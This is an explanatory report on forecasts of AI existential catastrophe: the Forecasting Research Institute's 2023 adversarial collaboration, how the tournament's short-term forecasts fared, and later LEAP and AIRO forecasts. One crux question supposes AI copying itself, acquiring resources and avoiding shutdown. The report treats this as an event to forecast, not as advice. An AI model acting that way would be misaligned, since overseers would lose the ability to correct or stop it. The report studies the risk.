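These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so we can't tell from them how common such teams were. Few of the most active participants changed their minds, which is evidence against the theory, but even they had to divide their attention among many subjects. In its next study, the institute gave a small group much more time to spend on AI alone.

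### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. The institute's 2023 study used this method for two months, with 11 people on each side.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other entrants. The organisers looked for the concerned participants first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. They chose people they expected to put the risk above 10%, several of whom had good records in short-term forecasting.

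The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is slightly broader than the tournament's definition of AI extinction, but it excludes a future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population.

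The sceptics read a series of essays on the importance of AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls and started online forum threads about the main disagreements. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

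Rosenberg and colleagues give the forecasts before and after:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the debate. GPT-4 had come out in March, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Of the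 other two, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 or 100 had not. This is fairly good evidence that too little engagement wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. But the sceptics had already spent four months in the tournament without being persuaded, so they were less likely to include people whom better arguments could easily have moved. The study therefore can't show how someone new to the subject would react.

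The study also provided further evidence on the argument about remote populations. The organisers asked participants for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants. This was about eight times the sceptics' forecast that AI would kill nearly everyone, and 1.6 times the concerned group's, so the ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell from 167 to 32. The possibility of survivors therefore mattered more to the sceptics, but it does not explain the remaining disagreement about whether AI would kill most people.

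### The search for questions that would change minds

Since arguments had not settled the disagreement, the organisers asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants suggested about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and each participant spent about ten minutes on every question. The four most promising of these 33 questions went on to a longer round, in which forecasters spent about an hour on each.

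For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. The organisers then calculated how much the answer would be expected to change each person's view, which they called the value of information. At least half of each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an effect of that size with two imaginary people:

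| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate before the answer | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |

These are substantial changes for a single question, but a question can matter to both people without bringing them closer. The organisers separately measured how much the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was expected to reduce the gap for the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%.

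There is a mathematical reason to expect a low figure. (The derivation and the example that follows are not the institute's.) Suppose two people agree that the chance of a "yes" is *p*. The concerned person's estimate of the risk will be *c*₁ after a "yes" and *c*₀ after a "no", and the sceptic's will be *s*₁ and *s*₀. If the concerned person stays the more worried of the two either way, the expected gap after the answer is

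*p*(*c*₁ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*c*₀ − *s*₀) = [*pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*c*₀] − [*ps*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀]

A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So if the concerned person and the sceptic agree on how likely a "yes" is, the expected gap between their estimates after they learn the answer is the same as the present gap. It is larger if one answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

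The best question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics put the chance of this finding at about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of the finding at 20%, and their estimate of the risk would go from 25% to 33% with it and to 23% without it. An outsider who trusted both equally would put the chance of the finding at 10.5%, the average of the two. The outsider would then expect the gap between their risk estimates to fall from 24.9 points to 23.9, or by about 4%. It falls because the outsider thinks a finding is unlikely, and without one the concerned person becomes slightly less worried. A finding would make both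 more worried and widen the gap.

The questions that mattered most to each group were otherwise quite different. The concerned group's top questions were mainly about progress in alignment research, though a war of at least a year between two major powers also ranked highly, perhaps because it could set off a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics' top questions were mainly about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability mattered little to either group, though they feature heavily in public debate. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people saw such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

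Better questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for them in another way. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions. The collaboration considered some of the ideas from those interviews. Several events together could also have more effect than any one alone, but the organisers did not ask how the answers to different questions were related, so nobody can calculate the combined effect.

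### Less risk or later risk

Events before 2030 explained little of the disagreement, so most of it had to concern later events. The organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes: extinction caused by AI, whether on purpose, by accident or through misuse; the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median forecast for the chance of at least one of these was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

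The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 167, but the groups nearly agreed about serious harm from AI in the long run. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rodriguez concluded in her interview with Karger that the sceptics were not confident that things would go well, and just expected them to take longer to go badly.

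That is probably part of the truth, but the forecasts being compared differ in outcome as well as date. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%. (This calculation is not the institute's.) Their forecast of existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that. Either they expected the danger to be concentrated in later centuries, or most of their 30% referred to outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe, such as widespread misery. The two groups may still disagree strongly about whether AI will ever cause extinction. Asking forecasters about the same outcome by 2100 and by 3000 would be a cleaner test.

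The survey that followed the tournament independently supports the idea that superforecasters expected the risk to come later, because it kept the outcome the same and changed only the date. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2200 was three times their median for 2100. The AI experts' median hardly rose between those dates, but it was still more than twice as high as the superforecasters'.

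The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, but they expected it to take another 350 years to become the dominant force. Some argued that AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. In its 2024 summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute lists this delay among the questions that need more research. The delay may explain much of the disagreement, because the concerned group expected AI to become the dominant force within a few decades.

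Many sceptics considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group looked instead at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, since humans have helped to wipe out large mammals on most continents. No past event shows which of these is the better comparison for AI.

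The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Such arguments can produce very different estimates depending on how the steps are arranged, even when each set of probabilities can seem reasonable on its own. The risk is about 8% if a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 60%, but about 41% if survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 90%.

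The sceptics may not have fully understood the concerned group's view on this point. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group listed a version of the second argument first when describing its own position. The group said that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. The sceptics left this out when they described the concerned group's view.

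Other readers disagreed about what the difference in reasoning meant. One thought it came from the subject and had little to do with temperament. Nothing like advanced AI has existed before, so sceptics can cite the historical record, while anyone predicting a break with it needs a theory. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. He added that people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have a personal stake in believing the danger is real, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake. If people chosen for their good judgement aren't persuaded by such an argument, he thought, that is strong evidence against it.

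How much weight the superforecasters' forecasts deserve depends on whether their judgement extends to this kind of question. They tend to distrust elaborate theories and expect slow change, which has served them well on questions about the next year or two, when change is usually slow. The same habit would make them late to recognise a real break with the past. The concerned group risks the opposite error, because people who find intricate arguments persuasive will sometimes accept a bad one.

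The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether the two groups would also reason differently about other subjects, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. It noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. Each group had only 11 people, so these are only ideas for further study. The institute later found no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

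## How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the first 38 tournament questions to resolve. The experts did better on AI, which advanced faster than either group expected. The questions, all resolved by mid-2025, covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. These results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

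### Overall accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term forecasts against what happened. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. The experts in this comparison were forecasting within their own fields.

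Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

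Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to the 84th percentile. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change formula, but not more accurate than trend extrapolation. The best-known forecasts of catastrophe and extinction are also medians, but a median cancels errors only when they point in different directions, not when most forecasters err the same way. Trend extrapolation can't replace the median for AI catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

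### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The institute reports the probability that each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on four measures:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
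| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts gave each of these outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but still below 50%. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. The institute did not calculate the ratios or this product. But all four outcomes depend largely on progress in language models, so they are related. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is closer to three. Entrants received only some of the short-range questions, so the expert figures may come from few people.

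The olympiad result depended partly on luck. The contest sets secondary-school students six problems, and systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more problem had been very hard, AI might have missed gold that year, and the forecasts would have looked better. But if Epoch AI is right, AI had already reached this level before the contest, so luck does little to excuse the low forecasts.

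According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023 and found that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

The tournament's forecasts of spending on AI were also low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch's estimates. Superforecasters put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million and expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year. Epoch's estimates were $60 million and 34% to 91.4% a year. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year would slightly more than double spending, while growth of 34% would multiply it by about ten. Experts of all kinds agreed with Epoch about the current cost but expected growth of only 5.7% to 19.5% a year.

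On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts were further off on both. In all six of these cases, they expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Part of their advantage on AI may reflect general optimism about technology rather than better knowledge of AI. But the experts on climate and AI were mostly different people, so these six cases aren't enough to tell.

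### Forecasts made since the tournament

AI continued to advance faster than most forecasters expected after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and things these leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

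Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and that Todd joined that August:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
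| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two measures, Todd's forecasts were too low even though he had expected more than most of the panel. The largest miss was in original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium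 Prize problems. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

He gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and because he wasn't sure this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% may be doubling each time, in which case the next three scores would be 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who expects another two percentage points each time would forecast 6%, 8% and 10%.

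Todd's review is less rigorous than the institute's study because he scored his own forecasts among others, chose which predictions to include, and included many that depend on the same trend. He also reports that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters have greatly underestimated what AI can do, but so far they have not underestimated its effect on the economy as a whole.

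### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared each quarter's median risk estimates for 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A clear correlation would have been a reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried participants more on long-term risk.

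The study could easily have missed a modest link. With about 160 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.155 in size to reach the usual standard of significance. Among only the 30 or so AI experts, it would have to be 0.36. Luck also affects people's scores, which makes any link between skill and beliefs look weaker than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Here, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. With a hypothetical reliability of 25% and a true correlation of 0.3, the study would find a correlation of about 0.15 on average, just too small to count as significant. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3, which a study of this size would very probably detect. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one.

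Luck probably played a large part. Each entrant answered only some of the questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, so nearly everyone scored well on them. Other questions had correlated outcomes, so a person who expected rapid progress in AI would have gained on several at once. Even a larger set of questions can leave a comparison inconclusive. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in late 2024, ten professional forecasters answered 122 questions and did better than the best of 44 AI forecasting programs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

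Another possible explanation is that, as Karger and colleagues found, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. If worried and unworried participants made similar short-term forecasts, the short-term results could hardly show which group was right.

Even a clear correlation would not show whether skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasts about 2100. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on this.

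### What the AI misses imply about risk

The underestimates of AI progress are evidence against late arrival dates for advanced AI. They aren't direct evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists, because none of the four AI measures concerned harm.

An error about when AGI will arrive could make the superforecasters' forecast of AI catastrophe far too low for 2030 while barely changing the one for 2100. Their medians imply that the risk of catastrophe, if AGI arrives by the date in question, is about 1% for 2030 and 2.8% for 2100. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by each date but kept those conditional risks, their forecast for 2030 would rise from 0.01% to 1%, nearly three times the AI experts' 0.35%. Their forecast for 2100 would rise only from 2.13% to 2.8%, still far below the experts' 12%.

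The errors may still bear indirectly on conditional risk, partly because an early arrival leaves less time for safeguards. Also, if superforecasters gave low figures for both progress and danger because they expect the world to change slowly, a mistake about progress should make them less confident in their low estimates of danger. But high benchmark scores don't weaken their argument that remote populations would survive, or that governments would respond to a serious threat. The absence of large economic effects so far also fits the sceptics' view that AI's abilities can grow much faster than its influence on the world.

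### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Several will test whether AI has begun to change the economy, including those on American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Others repeat the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, or cover global temperature, nuclear weapons and public health emergencies.

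#### The AGI question

Superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%. The question will resolve on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. In September 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reported him as saying that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI, which implies that it had not yet arrived. A year later, a headline from NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) said he believed that AI agents had human-like consciousness for all practical purposes. That claim doesn't answer the question, because it is about consciousness rather than the range of work AI can do.

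Other people already say that AGI exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* adds that the term's meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it. Bostrom's answer could therefore depend on which meaning he adopts as well as on what AI can do. Even so, with four years left, the superforecasters' 1% forecast now looks much too low.

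#### The "advanced AI" question

Another question was when a single system would meet four criteria, and AI now seems close to meeting most of them. MMLU results suggest that models can answer questions in many fields, and Todd's figures for competitive programming suggest that interview-level coding problems are no longer a serious obstacle.

The Turing test criterion is harder to judge. In a study at the University of California San Diego, language models told to adopt a human personality fooled judges more than half the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). But the conversations lasted five or 15 minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, while the tournament's criterion requires two hours of determined questioning.

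The remaining criterion is learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly. A related test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This suggests that it learns quickly, but someone would still have to test it, or another system, on the game itself. When this question resolves may therefore depend partly on when someone runs all four tests.

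Hadshar ranks the tournament's criteria between those of two Metaculus questions on general AI. Both questions were still open in July 2026, with median dates of September 2027 and November 2030. Superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that a system would meet the tournament's criteria by 2035, so if one did by the end of 2030, it would be an outcome they had thought unlikely.

### Why a 2030 without catastrophe would show little

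If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the superforecasters' 0.01% may seem to have beaten the AI experts' 0.35%. In fact, both groups thought a catastrophe very unlikely, so its absence would barely distinguish them. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under one forecast divided by its probability under the other, measures how much it would:

(1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0035) = 0.9999 / 0.9965 ≈ 1.0034

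Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end up 50.09% confident in the superforecasters' and 49.91% in the experts'. They would need about 880 independent results like this one to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1, but a catastrophe would favour the experts by 35 to 1.

The AGI question is a better test of the two groups:

| By the end of 2030 | If it happens | If it does not |
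|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 35 to 1 for the experts | 1.003 to 1 for the superforecasters |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 9 to 1 for the experts | 1.09 to 1 for the superforecasters |

If Nick Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists, that would be substantial evidence for the experts' view of when it would arrive, but little evidence about whether they were right about the danger.

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be only weak evidence against even much higher forecasts. The most worried superforecaster at the start of the tournament gave a 21.9% chance of AI extinction by 2030, and its absence would favour the superforecasters' median over that figure by only 1.28 to 1. Even the absence of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would do little to show which group's median was better. The ratio between the probabilities the groups gave to that outcome is 0.9787 divided by 0.88, or 1.11, so an observer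 who began undecided would be about 53% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

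## Newer dated forecasts from expert panels and AI models

The median expert in a mid-2026 survey gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. Four leading AI models, asked in September 2026, produced a median of 12.3%. Both sets of forecasts cover the tournament's three dates and use nearly the same definition of catastrophe, so they allow a comparison with the 2022 medians long before most of the questions resolve. (Calculations from medians are again not the institute's own unless a source is named.)

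### What LEAP's experts forecast

The panel for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that participants estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

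Participants also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forecasts that assume neither scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
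|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI domain experts in 2022, no scenario | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute's summary of the survey gives these medians for experts only, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still expected less danger.

The experts' forecast is 12.5 times as high for 2030, and five times as high for the later dates, if AI progress is rapid. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

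For 2050 and 2100, the 2022 experts' forecasts resemble LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress. LEAP's experts would therefore have to be almost sure of rapid progress to be as worried as the 2022 group, and their answers imply that they were far from sure. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, which should be at least as dangerous as the slow one. If *S* and *R* are the risks under slow and rapid progress, *P* is the overall risk and *r* is the chance of rapid progress, then

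*P* ≥ *S* + *r*(*R* − *S*), so *r* ≤ (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

For 2050, this limit is (2% − 1%) / (5% − 1%), or 25%. The limit is 24% using the 2030 forecasts and 38% using those for 2100. A forecaster who held all the median views would put the chance of rapid progress at no more than about a quarter. If that person instead thought slow and rapid progress equally likely and ruled out anything in between, the overall forecasts would rise to 0.54% for 2030, 3% for 2050 and 6% for 2100.

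*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about an earlier round, argues that LEAP's slowest scenario already describes AGI or something close to it. If so, the 2% forecast for 2100 is too high for a world in which AI stops improving. But AI has advanced quickly since the post appeared, so the scenario now looks less ambitious.

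The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid-progress scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow-progress scenario.

### Closer agreement about when AGI will arrive

In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters largely agreed. LEAP's eighth round, held from 20 April to 11 May, covered this question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

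- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that it happened, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

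Multiplying 80% by 50% gives the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050, which is 40%. The superforecasters reach 40% three years earlier, so their figure for 2050 is slightly higher. The next table compares these results with the 2022 forecasts of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

| Group | AGI by 2050: 2022 | AGI by 2050: 2026 | AGI by 2100: 2022 | AGI by 2100: 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
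| Superforecasters | 20.5% | Just over 40% | 74.8% | 80% |
| Experts | 46% | 40% | 87% | 80% |

The superforecasters' probability for 2050 doubled, while the experts' fell slightly. The years 2050 and 2047 leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so they are harder to compare with the median dates from 2022. Including that chance moves the experts' median to about 2057, assuming a steady chance of arrival between 2050 and 2065.

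LEAP and the tournament had different participants, but answers to another LEAP question show that people did change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more.

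Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some measures. Their median date for AI to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Earlier AGI arrival dates alone would raise the superforecasters' forecasts of catastrophe only modestly. Their 2022 medians imply a 3.6% risk of catastrophe by 2050 if AGI arrives by 2050, and a 2.8% risk by 2100 if it arrives by 2100. Combining those conditional risks with the new arrival forecasts gives about 1.5% by 2050, twice their 2022 median, and 2.3% by 2100, slightly above the original 2.13%.

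### Why the experts' forecasts are lower than in 2022

The experts' forecast of AI catastrophe by 2050 fell from 5% in 2022 to 2% in 2026. Changes in when they expected AGI to arrive explain little of this drop. Dividing 2% by the 40% chance of AGI gives a 5% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, compared with 10.9% in 2022.

| By | Conditional risk, 2022 | Conditional risk, 2026 | Fall due to arrival | Fall due to conditional risk | Total fall |
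|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10.9% | 5% | 1.15-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2100 | 13.8% | 6.3% | 1.09-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold |

For both forecast dates, the 2026 experts seem to have considered AGI less than half as dangerous as the 2022 experts did. The difference could come from a real change of opinion, a different definition, or a different set of people.

The change in the definition of AGI probably doesn't explain the lower 2026 figure. LEAP's criteria are demanding, and a stricter milestone is less likely to be reached but carries a higher risk if it is, so the change should have raised the figure. The definition of catastrophe hardly changed, although LEAP's requirement that AI cause it "directly" might exclude a few cases, such as a nuclear war in which AI played a minor part.

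The choice of experts is a more likely cause. The 2022 figure comes from 30 people who volunteered for four months of debate about catastrophic risks, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's panel is larger and includes economists and others who don't specialise in AI risk.

Forecasts of catastrophe from any cause also suggest that LEAP's experts are less pessimistic in general than the tournament's experts were. Their median for 2100 was 10%, compared with 20% among the tournament's experts of all kinds and 9% among its superforecasters. LEAP's experts are therefore close to the superforecasters on total risk, but AI accounts for half of the LEAP experts' total and only about a quarter of the superforecasters'.

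How the institute asked the question may also have affected the forecasts. LEAP participants answered a survey instead of taking part in a long tournament, and they gave forecasts for slow progress, rapid progress and overall. Someone who has just written 1% and 5% for two extreme cases is likely to choose a number in between for the overall risk.

The different panel is probably the main reason for the lower figures, though only asking the 2022 experts again would settle it. There is no direct evidence that individual experts lowered their estimates of catastrophe. By May 2026, LEAP had repeated only its question about AI's importance, and most of the movement in the answers was upwards. Some experts may still have become more confident that society can handle advanced AI. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict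 the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Forecasts from AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. It publishes forecasts of catastrophe from four AI models, with these medians on AI catastrophe:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
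| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

AIRO defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population and is proximately caused by AI. The institute selects the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

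The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly procedure in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the three models other than Opus 5 must all have given forecasts between 4.5% and 7.5%.

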